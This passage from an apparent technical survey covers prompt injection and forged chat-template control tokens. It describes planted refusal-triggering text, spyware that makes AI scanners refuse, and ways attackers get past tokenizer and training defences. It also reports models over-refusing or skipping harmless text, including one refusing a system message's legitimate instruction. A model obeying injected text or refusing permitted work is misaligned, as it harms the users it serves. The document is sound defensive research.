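The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the planted text from that of the decoy, because the account without planted text had no decoy. An ordinary decoy might have deterred some agents. Tracebit's later study, *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), suggests that this is unlikely to explain most of the effect. Its baseline account contained ordinary canaries, and agents still reached at least one objective in 70 of 71 runs. This evidence is indirect, because some of the models were different and the list of objectives differed somewhat.

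Tracebit has a commercial interest in these results and now offers the planted text as an option in its product. Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) reported the study but did not repeat the tests.

The July study did not include Claude Fable 5, Mythos or OpenAI's models. Anthropic had given Tracebit an exception to its cybersecurity restrictions for Opus only, and Fable 5's safeguards blocked the tests completely. The Opus result therefore applies to a model that was allowed to attack the account. For an attacker without that exception, the model might refuse before reaching the decoy.

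Tracebit also did not test uncensored models, which have had their safety training removed. Schneier (2026) points out in *Prompt Injections for Defense* that the method works only on agents with guardrails, and he expects more attackers to run models without them. If the provider runs the check rather than the model, even an unaltered model might behave differently elsewhere. Tracebit tested Chinese models through Chinese providers, so those results may not hold for someone who runs the same model on their own computers.

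Attackers who keep using guarded models can also adapt. TomWikiAssist's operator needed about a week to get around one fixed string. Tracebit's texts are harder to filter in general because the same topic can be worded in different ways. But Tracebit has published the texts it used, and an attacker could easily block those. After a refusal, an attacker could also remove the offending turn, as Anthropic tells every developer to do.

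The alert doesn't depend on how the model reacts. No agent in the July study completed an attack without triggering an alert. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026) describes earlier tests in which canaries gave defenders about eight minutes' warning before the best models took a critical action. Defenders have more time if the planted text works.

The October study used "context bomb" for a wider range of traps, such as a fake security report that labels real targets as decoys. It excluded refusals from its results, so they neither support nor contradict the July figures. With all nine traps in place, agents reached an objective in 13 of 70 runs. These traps do not depend on the model refusing, so they might also work on uncensored models. However, Tracebit found that more capable models were harder to deceive, and OpenAI's Astra still reached an objective in eight of ten runs.

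### Malware that makes its inspector refuse

Malware authors used this kind of text before Tracebit did. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an analysis of spyware that carries text on forbidden topics in a code comment, which the computer skips when it runs the program. An AI scanner that reads the comment may refuse to continue before it reaches the malicious code. According to SC Media, researchers at the security company Socket found such text in Python packages, including legitimate biology tools that attackers had infected.

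In Tracebit's tests, the defender plants the text and the model works for the attacker, while in the spyware case the roles are reversed. In both cases, the safety check responds to the content without information about which side planted it, so anyone who can supply content to the model can trigger the check.

Socket's researchers note that conventional scanners still work against the spyware trick, because they look for known patterns or observe what the program does. The trick threatens systems that ask a language model first and do not isolate the file as untrusted text. There are no success rates for it comparable to Tracebit's.

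### False stops and missed stops

Anthropic's test string triggered a refusal whenever the exact string was present, whatever the conversation was about. This made it useful for testing and easy for outsiders to use, but an operator could block it by replacing a single string. The trigger did not detect danger, so any refusal it caused outside a test was a mistake, and Anthropic could remove it without making Claude less safe.

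A classifier's judgement depends on the wording of a text and on what surrounds it. Tracebit found that texts which caused a refusal on their own mostly failed to do so once an agent had already read tens of thousands of tokens, and it had to try many candidates to find ones that still worked. A classifier is therefore less predictable for an attacker, but it also makes mistakes when there is no attacker. spokes-wiki's *Claude API* (2026), a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation, records that harmless work in a restricted area can still trigger a refusal.

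Like a role probe, a classifier scores a text and triggers an action if the score passes a threshold the provider chooses. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous requests but also stops more harmless ones. The invented figures below show this trade-off for a service that receives a million requests, of which 100 are dangerous.

| Threshold | Dangerous requests stopped | Dangerous requests missed | Harmless requests stopped |
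|---|---|---|---|
| Higher: catches 95%, wrongly stops 0.1% | 95 | 5 | About 1,000 |
| Lower: catches 99%, wrongly stops 1% | 99 | 1 | About 10,000 |

The lower threshold stops four more dangerous requests and about 9,000 more harmless ones. That could be sensible if a single missed request might help someone kill many people, but poor if the worst outcome is a rude reply.

Planted text makes the choice harder because the classifier may be right about the topic. The spyware's comment does concern something forbidden, but stopping the scanner is a mistake because its operator never asked for help with that topic. A classifier that was better at recognising topics would still stop the scanner, perhaps more reliably.

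If the provider checked only what the user writes and ignored tool output, a user could put a forbidden request in a document and ask the model to carry it out. For the most dangerous topics, a provider has good reason to check everything and accept some false stops. A narrower check could test only whether the model's reply gives dangerous help, regardless of what the model has read. A scanner could then describe a suspicious file without triggering a stop, as long as it didn't repeat the file's contents. But this check could miss an agent that causes harm through a series of innocent-looking steps.

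The harm from a false stop also depends on what the software does next. If a malware scanner treats a refusal as a clean result, a false stop lets the malware through. Olejnik recommends marking the assessment as incomplete and sending the file through a check that doesn't use a language model. He would also handle each file separately, so that one refusal cannot stop a whole batch.

Operators can easily miss these refusals because Anthropic returns them as successful responses and marks them "succeeded" in batches, so software that checks only for errors won't find them. Anthropic now advises developers to retry refused requests automatically on another Claude model. This should let many harmless requests go through, but an outsider's text could still influence which model handles a request, and the replacement may be less capable.

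Defenders who plant text also have to consider false stops, since their own agents might read it. Tracebit suggests using text that affects only models the company does not use. That protects the company's agents, but attackers can avoid the stop by using the same model as the company. Tracebit also suggests putting the text where legitimate agents have little reason to look. An agent fixing a fault usually needs one particular password, whereas an intruder is more likely to read them all.

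Providers also have to decide whether to tell users about a stop. Anthropic at first limited Claude's help with some AI development work without telling users. It agreed to make those safeguards visible after protests in June 2026, according to *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). A visible refusal lets an honest user rephrase the request or find the text that caused it. It also shows someone testing planted text which versions trigger a stop. But a hidden limit would give users with harmless tasks, such as TomWikiAssist's operator, even less information than a policy violation in a log.

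## Defences in the tokenizer

An operator can stop typed text from becoming control tokens by having the software refuse text that contains a control token's name, delete or change the name, or encode it as ordinary tokens. The software can also tokenize each message separately from the template, so that only the template can add control tokens.

A defence also has to handle harmless text that names control markers. Suppose a colleague emails the mail assistant's user a tutorial on chat templates, and the tutorial quotes the names of two markers. The user asks the assistant to summarise the tutorial and copy out its example.

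### Refusing the text

OpenAI's tiktoken, on its default settings, would raise an error on the tutorial, and the user would get no summary unless the developer had planned for this. LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, keeps the same default in a tool that splits long documents. One page about tokenizers could stop a company from loading its technical manuals into a search system.

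A tokenizer that refuses text containing a marker's name keeps markers out. However, anyone who can add a document to the collection can include such a name and stop a program that doesn't handle the resulting error.

Developers can safely remove the error by emptying `disallowed_special`, the list of names that raise it, so that tiktoken encodes those names as ordinary tokens. Adding a name to `allowed_special` also removes the error, but tiktoken then converts that name into a real special token, which lets outsiders insert the control token. Developers can avoid the choice by using `encode_ordinary`, which ignores special tokens, for all message text.

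### Deleting or changing the marker

Some developers leave this problem to their users. The documentation for ochafik's *minja.hpp*, a small template library, states that there is no standard way to escape special tokens and advises users to clean messages themselves before applying a template. It doesn't recommend a particular method because each model reacts differently.

Yang and colleagues tested three ways of cleaning a message: deleting each marker, replacing it with a placeholder, and swapping its characters for wider lookalikes. They compared these with encoding the marker as ordinary tokens, using their 200 questions about harmless text that quotes markers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over five models.

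| Defence | Copy the text | Name the first marker | Count the markers | Redact the markers | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 | 20.0 | 6.4 | 0.8 | 8.5 |
| Delete | 0.0 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| Placeholder | 0.0 | 9.2 | 32.8 | 50.0 | 23.0 |
| Similar characters | 0.0 | 9.2 | 39.6 | 47.6 | 24.1 |
| Ordinary tokens | 74.0 | 81.2 | 42.8 | 41.6 | 59.9 |

Deletion removes the names before the text reaches the model, so the model can't copy the tutorial's example correctly, and the user might not notice that anything is missing. Placeholders and similar characters did about as well as ordinary tokens when the task didn't depend on a marker's exact spelling. All the test texts contained markers, so the scores don't show how often the problem would come up in practice. It would be rare in a service that sorts restaurant reviews and common in a coding assistant used by people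 who build chat software.

The same defences had mixed effects on attacks. The next table gives attack success rates in per cent when the system message only described the model's job. The last column shows the rates for a forged user message with misspelled markers, which never become special tokens. The rates for forged tool results come from the two models whose templates have a tool role.

| Defence | Forged user message | Forged system message | Forged tool result | Misspelled markers |
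|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 46.9 | 33.1 | 93.0 |
| Delete | 74.6 | 64.5 | 34.0 | 93.0 |
| Placeholder | 77.8 | 61.8 | 64.4 | 93.0 |
| Similar characters | 94.7 | 59.7 | 23.8 | 93.0 |
| Ordinary tokens | 92.8 | 68.0 | 7.4 | 93.0 |

Deleting markers stopped more forged user messages than encoding them as ordinary tokens, presumably because deletion removes the marker's text as well as its ID. The difference was largest on Ministral-3-8B, where forged user messages succeeded 7.8% of the time with deletion and 67.2% with ordinary tokens. But misspelled markers still succeeded 77.0% of the time on that model with deletion, because the filter matches only the exact names.

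Placeholders sometimes made attacks more successful. On Ministral-3-8B, forged tool results never succeeded without a defence, but succeeded 76.7% of the time when a placeholder replaced each marker. When the markers were deleted instead, the forgeries succeeded 1.7% of the time, so the placeholder itself seems to have helped the attacker.

### Encoding the marker as ordinary tokens

Hugging Face's option for this is `split_special_tokens`, which Willison dates to an August 2023 release. When it works, the model receives every character of the tutorial and can copy the example. Turning it on can go wrong in two ways.

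Applying the option to the whole prompt is a mistake. If an application joins the messages with the template and then tokenizes the result with the option on, the tokenizer also splits the template's own markers, and the model loses the real boundaries. Hugging Face notes that passing the option changes the tokenizer's internal state. A program that uses one tokenizer for several jobs should therefore check that the setting doesn't carry over from one job to the next.

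The option also fails to split some markers. Each token that a developer adds to the vocabulary has a field in the model's configuration that declares whether it is special, and the option splits only special tokens. Developers often declare role markers special but not the markers around tool calls, tool results and the model's reasoning. One likely reason is that software can drop special tokens when it turns the model's output back into text, and a parser needs the tool markers to find the calls.

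In September 2026, Zhan and colleagues measured how common this gap is. They took the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub that had a chat template and a tokenizer that loaded without custom code. Many of these models share a tokenizer setup, so there were only 67 distinct configurations. In 33 of them, covering 255 models, the option left at least one tool or reasoning marker intact. The number of such markers ranged from 1 to 19, with a median of 4.

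They counted a marker only if typing its name in a message put its ID into a prompt that would not otherwise contain it. The count is a lower bound because it leaves out markers that the template inserts anyway, and an extra copy of one of those could still create a false boundary. The option covered role markers much better and missed a role marker in only four of the 400 models.

Yang and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method. Among their 256 models, 56.6% still converted at least one typed marker name into a control token with the option on. The share was 84.7% for Qwen models and 72.2% for DeepSeek models, but zero for the 16 models from Meta, Google and OpenAI. With the option on, 5.1% of their altered spellings of marker names also produced a control token, rising to 18.3% on Qwen3.8-27B.

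llama.cpp's *llama : fix pre-tokenization of non-special added tokens* deals with the same distinction. The change made the tokenizer match added tokens that are not declared special before it splits the remaining text. It also made the tool that converts models to llama.cpp's format identify which of those tokens are really control tokens. Gemma models converted earlier had to go through the tool again to get the corrected behaviour, so an operator's protection may depend on when somebody made the model file.

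### What an attacker gains from the missed markers

To test whether the missed markers matter, Zhan and colleagues forged a second tool result using only markers that the option leaves intact. They measured the gap between its success rates with special tokens and with ordinary ones, matched for length as in their main experiment. The table shows this gap in percentage points for direct-harm cases, for both the forged tool result and a forged system message in the same experiment. The last column shows how much less often the forged tool result succeeded than the forged system message when both had their special tokens.

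| Model | Gap, forged system message | Gap, forged tool result | Lower success of tool forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.4 | 11.7 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.7 | 19.9 | 18.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 60.2 | 15.7 | 50.7 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 58.8 | 9.4 | 45.2 |

Turning on the option for any of these models would leave 9.4 to 19.9 points of attack success that encoding the tool markers as ordinary tokens would have removed. The option would still block the special tokens in the more successful of the two attacks, so it is worth having, particularly on GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS-36B, but it doesn't fully protect tool output. Llama-3.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss models have no undeclared tool markers, so the option covers all their tool markers.

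### Building the sequence from separate parts

The most reliable approach is to stop using one function for both the template and the messages. The software writes the template's markers directly as IDs and converts everything else with an encoder that knows no marker names. If E′ is that encoder, the sequence is

template IDs, E′(first message), template IDs, E′(second message), and so on.

Some libraries already work roughly this way. torchtune, a PyTorch library for training models, encodes the text with no special tokens allowed and then adds the start and end tokens by ID. Mistral's tokenizer also adds its control tokens separately from the text. However, this protection depends on calling the right function. According to a comment in vLLM's code for Mistral's tokenizer, developers should never use the plain encoding function for chat and must use the chat-template function instead.

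Zhan and colleagues describe how to build E′ for tokenizers that lack it. They copy the tokenizer and remove only the step that looks for special names. The copy encodes the untrusted text, the original encodes the text before and after it, and the software joins the three lists of IDs. The method needs no training and also covers markers that the configuration doesn't declare special.

Calling the innermost part of the tokenizer directly also bypasses the search for special names, but it damages ordinary text because it skips the steps that prepare text for splitting. Spaces at the start of the text and some accents disappear, and emoji produce no tokens. A developer who tested only with marker names would miss this damage, because those names consist of plain characters.

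Removing the search for control-token names is enough only if the IDs of all control tokens lie outside the ordinary vocabulary. Otherwise the splitter itself could assemble a control token, as it could with five of the tool markers in Kimi-K2. For such models, Zhan and colleagues list every way of dividing the text into known tokens, rule out those that use a control token, and take the shortest division left. At least one division always remains, because the vocabulary contains a token for each of the 256 possible bytes.

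The previous method requires the operator to know which parts of the prompt are untrusted. Yang and colleagues avoid this by treating all message content alike, including the user's own messages. Their software fills in the template with a placeholder for each message, then splits the result at every marker the template wrote. It converts those markers to token IDs and passes the text between them to an encoder that doesn't recognise marker names. It encodes each stretch of text between markers as a single piece, so ordinary text produces the same tokens as before.

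These defences appear to disrupt ordinary work very little. On attack-free prompts, Yang and colleagues' method produced exactly the same tokens as standard software for all five models. Zhan and colleagues found no changed tokens in 545 harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo or in 17 tool responses from InjecAgent. In 57 attack-free agent tasks, the success rate was 69.0% with their encoder and 64.9% without it. The unchanged tokens are stronger evidence than the success rates, because the difference in success rates is within the noise and the test could have missed a real effect of up to about 13 points.

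llama.cpp's newer template engine keeps the two kinds of text apart by labelling them. The finished prompt is a list of pieces, each with a flag for whether it came from the input, and the server can use the flags to decide where to recognise special tokens. llama.cpp's documentation notes two side effects. Some templates build a role marker by putting the message's role between brackets, and the engine treats the role as input, so the result is no longer a control token. The engine also encodes a space that the template adds before a message separately, which can change how the first word divides into tokens.

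Another weakness is that untrusted text can lose its input flag when a template mixes it with text of its own. An operation such as joining a list flags the result as input only if every part was input. Simple concatenation avoids this by keeping the pieces separate.

The table summarises the settings and the failures that remain.

| Software | Setting | Default | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
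| Hugging Face Transformers | `split_special_tokens` | Off | Undeclared markers stay whole, and the template's own markers split if the option covers the full prompt |
| tiktoken | `allowed_special` and `disallowed_special` | Error on any marker name | Outside text can stop the job, or a developer can silence the error by allowing the marker |
| Mistral's tokenizer | Use of the chat function | Control tokens added by ID | Other software may build the prompt as a string and convert typed names |
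| llama.cpp's `/tokenize` endpoint | `parse_special` | On | Typed names become special tokens unless the caller turns it off |
| llama.cpp's template engine | `mark_input` | Needs switching on | Later software may ignore the flags, and mixed text can lose them |

### When attackers adapt

Ordinary encoding looks very effective on most models when tested against an attacker who copies the model's template exactly. But an attacker who knows about the defence has no reason to keep using the exact markers.

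Zhan and colleagues therefore tested the defence against six alternative spellings fixed in advance, and then against the best one found in a wider search. They chose that spelling using one set of cases and measured its success on a separate set. The table gives the attacker's highest direct-harm success rate, in per cent, for each setting.

| Model | No defence | Defence, six fixed alternatives | Defence, wider search |
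|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85.7 | 74.9 | 81.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.0 | 52.8 | 92.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 72.0 | 26.3 | 70.4 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8 | 33.0 | 72.6 |

Against the six fixed alternatives, the defence lowered the attack success rate by 10.8 to 51.8 points. On Llama-3.1 and Seed-OSS-36B, the best of the six did only 1 or 2 points better than the same instruction without any markers had done in the main experiment, so forging markers gave almost no advantage. The wider search brought the success rate back to within 1.6 to 12.2 points of the rate without a defence. For data theft on Qwen3-8B, the defence did not lower the rate at all. The wider search can get around the defence because a model can respond to some ordinary tokens much as it responds to a real marker.

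These attackers could test many alternatives on the model they were attacking, which is realistic for open-weight models because anyone can download a copy. A stranger who doesn't know which model reads the email would find this harder. But one person can do the search and share the result, so an operator shouldn't assume every attacker must repeat it.

The results also show that the measured benefit of a tokenizer defence depends on the attack used to test it. On Llama-3.1, the same defence appears to remove 58 points against a copied template, 45 against the fixed alternatives and 6 against the search. An operator who tests only with the model's published markers will get the 58-point figure, which overstates the protection against the other attacks.

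### The limits of the guarantee

A tokenizer can guarantee that untrusted text never becomes a control token by using an encoder that has no way to produce one from text. Yang and colleagues' encoder works this way, so none of the altered marker names they tried produced a control token.

The guarantee holds only if all outside text goes through that encoder and the resulting IDs go straight to the model. If one program encodes the conversation safely, turns it back into a string and sends it to another program that tokenizes it again, the typed names can become control tokens. The tokenizer also can't protect a service that lets callers submit token IDs.

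Software that acts on token IDs benefits fully. If the tokenizer had encoded typed placeholder names as ordinary tokens, vLLM would not have counted false image placeholders, and the crash described earlier would not have happened. The tutorial in the user's mailbox would also reach the model complete and without false message boundaries.

The model benefits less, because the tokenizer can't make it ignore text that imitates a user's message. Such an imitation is ordinary text, which a correctly working tokenizer has to pass on unchanged. The software that builds the prompt can distinguish template tokens from message tokens, but a standard model receives only the token IDs and their order.

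## Marking the source of text inside the model

The application tracks which message each piece of text came from and could pass this information to the model along with the token IDs. For example, it could label every token, so that the six tokens of the email about Friday's lunch all arrived marked as tool output. The sender determines the IDs by choosing the words, but no wording could change the labels, because they are not text.

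A standard model has no place for such a label, so researchers have to change what the model receives and then train it to use the change. The table shows what several designs would do to the word "noon" in the email (position 27 in the earlier sequence), where v is the ordinary input vector of "noon".

| Design | What the model receives for "noon" |
|---|---|
| Standard model | v, at position 27 |
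| Separate fields | v, between markers reserved for data |
| Defensive tokens | v, with five trained vectors at the start of the prompt |
| Role vector | v + r, where r is the same for all tool output |
| Rotation | v turned through 90 degrees |
| Position gap | v, at position 27 + d, where d is a fixed jump |
| Parallel streams | v + e, in a sequence that holds only tool output |

Most published tests use two or three roles and a single exchange, so they don't cover a mailbox agent with a long history.

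### Training on separate fields

*StruQ* (2024) introduced "structured queries", in which a program in front of the model puts the operator's prompt and the outside data into separate fields. Developers train the model to follow only the instructions in the prompt field. Half of the training examples are ordinary, and the other half have an instruction planted in the data, which the model is trained to ignore. The operator's software assigns each text to a field, but only markers in the token sequence convey that assignment to the model.

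SecAlign, a later method by some of the same researchers, also trains on wrong replies. It pairs each planted instruction with two replies, one that does what the operator asked and one that does what the attacker asked. Training makes the first more likely and the second less likely. Meta SecAlign (2025) applied the approach to Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters.

Reserved markers around the data do little unless the training examples include attacks. In *Instructional Segment Embedding*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-13B on ordinary examples and found that planted instructions succeeded 49.4% of the time with the markers and 49.2% without them. When the training examples included attacks, the rates fell to 0.8% and 7.7%. But all of those attacks came at the end of the data. When the researchers also put attack text at the beginning, the model with markers followed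 it 17.1% of the time.

A model may also learn to refuse anything that sounds like an attack, whoever wrote it. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modelled on the instruction hierarchy, then told it to set aside its restrictions. The model rightly refused 99.8% of the time when this instruction was in the user's message, but it also refused 99.2% of the time when the instruction was in the system message, where the operator has the authority to lift restrictions. Before the fine-tuning, the rates were 100% for the user's message and 74% for the system message, so the training made the model less sensitive to where the instruction came from.

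In *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five new vectors on StruQ's training examples and left the model's weights unchanged. The vectors contain about 20,000 numbers in all, and a developer can put them before the prompt or leave them out. No outsider can type anything similar. The absolute values in a defensive vector add up to about 4,300 on average, compared with 34 for a vector from the normal vocabulary of Llama 3.1 8B.

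These vectors are a protected signal, but they don't indicate where text came from. They are the same and in the same position in every request, so the model still has to use the usual markers to find the boundary of the data.

The next table averages Chen and colleagues' results over four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The attack columns show success rates in per cent. The optimised attacks came from an automated search with access to the model's internals, including the defensive vectors. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the model's answers over GPT-4's on ordinary requests.

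| Defence | Fixed attacks | Optimised attacks | Attacks on tool calls | Answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6 | 95.2 | 26.6 | 29.8 |
| StruQ, all weights trained | 0.0 | 28.8 | 0.6 | 28.1 |
| SecAlign, small set of added weights | 0.6 | 37.4 | 2.0 | 28.7 |
| Five defensive tokens | 1.7 | 48.8 | 5.2 | 29.7 |

All three defences look nearly perfect against fixed attacks. Using search to optimise the attacks restores much of their success, as it did against the tokenizer defences, but the effect is far larger on some models than others. With SecAlign, optimised attacks succeeded 1.0% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B and 81.7% on Falcon3-7B.

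### Adding a vector for the role

Role markers stand only at the edges of a message, so in a long document most tokens are far from the nearest one. Wu and colleagues expected the signal to fade with distance and decided to put it into every token. They used four roles (system, user, data and the model's own output) and trained one vector for each. A token x with role h enters the model as

E(x) + S(h),

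where E(x) is its ordinary input vector and S(h) is the vector for its role. The sender of an email chooses x, and the operator's software sets h.

With ordinary training examples, the role vector lowered the average attack success rate on Llama-2-13B from 49.4% to 33.7%. The rate fell most, from 92.8% to 59.6%, for an attack that fakes a finished answer and then adds a new instruction, which is the closest of these attacks to role spoofing. When the training included attacks, the role vector still helped against attack text in unfamiliar places, lowering the rate from 17.1% to 9.7%. The model answered ordinary requests about as well as before. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the method offers limited protection against attackers who adapt to it.

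A later test with the same model found almost no benefit from role vectors. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) measured a success rate of 45.3% without them and 44.2% with them. The comparison model already had reserved markers and a prompt explaining which part was data, which may have left less for the role vectors to add. In the same paper, a simple classifier could separate instructions from data perfectly in the vectors entering the model, but much less well in later layers.

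### Rotating the vectors of data

Zverev and colleagues' own method rotates the input vectors of data tokens and leaves those of instruction tokens alone. In two dimensions, a rotation through an angle θ turns the vector (x₁, x₂) into

(x₁ cos θ − x₂ sin θ, x₁ sin θ + x₂ cos θ).

At 90 degrees, cos θ is 0 and sin θ is 1, which leaves (−x₂, x₁). If the vector for "noon" were (3, 1), it would stay (3, 1) in the user's request and become (−1, 3) in an email. Both have the same length, and they are at right angles because 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. Real input vectors have thousands of numbers, and the method treats them in pairs:

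(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) → (−x₂, x₁, −x₄, x₃, …).

The rotation adds no trainable parameters, but the model has to learn what a rotated vector means. Zverev and colleagues trained six base models on about 52,000 ordinary instructions, none of them attacks. Of the eight angles they tried on Qwen3-8B, 90 degrees best separated instructions from data.

The separation score measures whether a model carries out an unrelated request when it appears among the instructions but not when it appears in the data. The rotation raised this score by 12 to 44 percentage points, depending on the model. The average success rate of the attacks that StruQ's developers had used fell from 45.6% to 28.1%. On a benchmark of instructions hidden in emails, web pages and tables, it fell from 14.7% to 4.9%.

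To check that the rotation was responsible, the researchers left the planted requests in place but gave the tokens in them unrotated vectors. The model then carried out the requests almost twice as often. This is good evidence that the model uses the signal, though it also carried out some requests when their tokens had rotated vectors.

The rotation's effect depended heavily on the model, which the averages don't show. On Qwen3-8B, it lowered the success rate of the StruQ attacks from 47.0% to 8.1%, although the rate without it varied widely between training runs. On Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell only from 43.3% to 41.3%. Yet in the Llama model, a classifier could tell rotated tokens from unrotated ones with 100% accuracy at the input, and the two remained easy to tell apart in later layers.

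Llama 3.1 8B still followed about two in five planted instructions, even though the source label could not be forged and reached the model intact. A protected label gives the model reliable information about a token's origin, but whether the model acts on that information depends on its weights, which are learned from training examples, as they are in a model without labels.

Like a role marker, the label records where the application put a text, not who wrote it. If the model copies part of an email into its own reply or notes, the copy would count as the model's words unless the software tracked its source. Single-exchange tests can't show how often that would matter.

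### Gaps in the position numbers

A model also receives each token's position. Wang and colleagues used this to separate the system message from the user's by leaving a gap between their positions. If the system message ends at position 8, the user's message normally starts at 9. With a gap of 1,000, it starts at 1,009, and positions then rise by one per token as usual. An outsider can't create such a gap by typing, because typed text affects positions only through its length.

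Wang and colleagues report that training with the gap made their models substantially better at separating the two roles. The models had already used position as a shortcut, and the gap turns position into a cue that the operator controls.

With only two roles, a jump can mark the start of the user's message. An agent also has tool outputs and its own earlier replies, so a jump of fixed size would show that a new message had started but not whose it was. The model would still have to read the role from the marker, or the designers would need a different jump size for each role.

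### Parallel streams

*Multi-Stream LLMs* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single sequence with several parallel streams. One holds the system's text, one the user's, and one the model's replies, and others can hold the model's reasoning or tool output. At every step the model reads one token from each input stream and writes one to each output stream. Much of the motivation is speed, because the model can start answering while the user is still typing.

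Each stream has its own position count and its own trained vector, which the software adds to every token in that stream. Software decides which stream a text enters, so the format needs no role markers that an outsider could imitate. But when the model computes the next token in any stream, it can use all the earlier tokens in every stream, because otherwise it could not answer the user.

For the security tests, Su and colleagues trained two base models on ordinary instructions, once with separate streams and once with the same text in a single sequence. They put the attacks in the user's stream. The table shows attack success rates in per cent.

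| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, one sequence | Qwen2.5-7B, streams | Qwen3-4B, one sequence | Qwen3-4B, streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions from StruQ | 76.0 | 42.2 | 80.7 | 41.9 |
| Getting past an access code | 75.6 | 54.8 | 74.6 | 47.1 |
| Extracting a secret password | 97.6 | 96.2 | 98.8 | 95.7 |

Streams cut the success rate of planted instructions by more than 33 percentage points on both models, but did little to protect the password. The gain on planted instructions may also depend on a weak baseline. Zverev and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on similar data in a single sequence, and the same kind of attack succeeded only 60.3% of the time before they added the rotation. Afterwards it succeeded 34.7% of the time. The two studies trained their models differently, so these results can't be used to rank the methods, but they suggest that streams are not yet clearly better than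 simpler labels.

### No tests with forged special tokens

Edelman and colleagues point out that the studies of role vectors, position gaps and streams did not test injections that contain forged special tokens. The faked answers in Wu and colleagues' tests are similar, but they imitate a format in plain text.

With role vectors, a forged marker in an email would enter the model as the marker's vector plus the vector for data. The model might treat the marker as data because of the added vector, or it might still respond to it as a real marker. In the vector swaps described earlier, Llama-3.1 followed forged messages just as often when the nearest ordinary token's vector replaced the marker's, so a small change to the vector may not be enough to prevent this. However, that model had not been trained with role labels.

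In ASIDE, the risk from a forged marker depends on how the software handles special tokens in the data field. Zverev and colleagues gave all special tokens the unrotated vectors used for instructions. If a program did this for every special token it found, a typed marker that the tokenizer had converted would get the same vector as the template's own. If it rotated everything from the data field, the forged marker would be rotated too. An operator can avoid this dependence by using an encoder that never turns outside text into special tokens, so tokenizer defences remain useful even when the input is labelled.

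### What happens to harmless text

A model can resist planted instructions by skipping any text that looks like an instruction, but this is a serious fault when the model is translating. If a letter includes the sentence "Please reply by Monday", the translation should include it too.

Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, built 1,168 tests that show whether a model obeys inserted text, treats it as data or skips it. In one test, the model has to list every university named in a text, to which an outsider has added a question asking which state Stanford University is in. The model answers "California" if it obeys the question, includes Stanford in the list if it treats the question as data, and leaves Stanford out if it skips the question. Earlier tests would have counted both lists as successful defences.

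The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B as percentages. The rows don't add up to 100 because an answer can both obey the planted text and use it as data, or do neither.

| Defence | Obeyed the text | Skipped it | Used it as data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 7.7 | 50.2 |
| Role vectors | 14.0 | 20.3 | 53.6 |
| Rotation (ASIDE) | 5.7 | 24.7 | 39.6 |
| Defensive tokens | 1.9 | 53.7 | 37.7 |
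| Meta SecAlign | 0.7 | 26.1 | 67.0 |

Every defence made the model skip more text. Meta SecAlign and the defensive tokens were almost equally secure, but the defensive tokens made the model skip about twice as much. Chen and colleagues had found that their tokens caused almost no loss of usefulness. The results are compatible because Chen and colleagues measured usefulness on general requests, while all of Hermon and colleagues' tests contain text that resembles an instruction.

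Hermon and colleagues define fidelity as the share of answers that did not skip the text, which gives ASIDE 75.3%. This definition is generous, because more than a third of ASIDE's answers neither used the text nor cleanly skipped it. Those answers include wrong counts, refusals and incoherent replies. The rotation may not be the cause of these failures, since Zverev and colleagues trained their models on a fairly small set of instructions, and a model with so little training could fail at these tasks anyway.

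Hermon and colleagues tested 48 combinations of model, defence and reasoning setting, and none had low rates of both obeying planted texts and skipping them. Among commercial models without an added defence, Claude Opus 4.6 obeyed 14.8% of the planted texts and skipped 32.3%, while Gemini 3 Flash obeyed 36.6% and skipped 9.6%. With more reasoning, models mostly obeyed less often but skipped about as much.

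Whether to skip a suspicious sentence depends on what each mistake would cost. If α is the probability that the sentence is an attack, Hermon and colleagues calculate that a system should drop it when

α > F / (F + H),

where F is the cost of losing a harmless sentence and H is the cost of obeying an attack. For an agent that can move money, H might be 99 times F, and the system should drop anything with more than a 1% chance of being an attack. For a translator the costs might be the other way round, and it should keep anything below 99%.

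This calculation allows only two choices, to keep the sentence or drop it. Marking origin is meant to allow a better one, in which the model keeps the sentence but gives it no authority. Training can move a model in that direction. Hermon and colleagues further trained Meta SecAlign's 8-billion-parameter model to prefer using planted text as data over skipping it, and skipping it over obeying it. On document editing, which the new training did not include, the share of texts the model skipped fell from 53.5% to 16.8%, and it obeyed only 0.7%. Much of the lost usefulness therefore came from what the earlier training had rewarded. These tests used fixed attacks, so they do not show whether the retrained model would do as well against an attacker who adapts.

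### An argument that separation cannot be perfect

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that no amount of training can guarantee safety in a standard model, which gives a token the same input vector whoever wrote it. They consider inputs in which a trusted instruction is followed by untrusted text. The outputs that matter are control actions, such as refusing a request, calling a tool or writing to memory.

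They define a property called semantic-faithful control. Let C(s, u) be the probabilities of the various control actions. The property requires that

C(s, u) = C(s, u′) whenever u and u′ mean the same.

Rewording an email, for example, should not change whether the assistant calls a tool. The argument that a standard model cannot guarantee this has three premises.

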